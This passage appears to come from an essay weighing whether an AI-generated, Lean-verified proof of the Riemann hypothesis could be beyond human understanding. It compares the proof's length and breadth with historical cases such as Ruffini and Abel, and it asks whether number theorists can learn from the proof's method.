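The Riemann proof is the only one of these cases that might suggest that some ideas are beyond human understanding, but its length is weak evidence for that. Yampolskiy argued that some AI explanations will be too long for people to understand, but Sernau's readable edition of this proof, produced in five days, is about 98% shorter than the original. Human mathematicians have shortened proofs by similar amounts, though more slowly. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to nearly prove that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves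 equations of the fifth degree, and most people ignored him. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof.

Breadth is a more serious obstacle. If the argument needs a dozen fields, hardly anyone knows enough to follow all of it, and Alpöge admits to being out of his depth in part of it. Experts in each field can still divide up the work and explain their parts to one another, as mathematicians did with other very large proofs. This may take years, but it doesn't require a new kind of mind.

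Closure would require a step that Lean accepts but that experts in the field still can't understand after years of trying, even with good explanations from the AI. Nobody has reported such a step, but nobody could have identified one by early December, fifteen days after the release. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page attempt on the problem by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An expert can need months to read a colleague's manuscript, so two weeks is far too short to conclude that a machine's proof is beyond human understanding.

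The difficulty so far is most likely due to the breadth of the argument and the way the AI presented it. Progress in the first two weeks is encouraging, but it has mostly been on the parts that were already close to familiar mathematics. If closure exists, it would show up in the estimate behind the ceiling.

Although Claude writes badly, it may also be unusually easy to learn from because it learned mathematics from human books and papers. People invented most of the concepts in its proof. A system that developed its mathematics alone, as AlphaZero did with chess, might form concepts much further from ours, and Lean would still accept its proofs.

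Alpöge expects the method behind the Riemann proof to prove a still more general version of the hypothesis. If number theorists can extend it that far without an AI's help, or use it on some other problem, that will be a fairly clear sign that they have learned something from the proof, as the grandmasters did when they applied what they had learned to new positions on their own.
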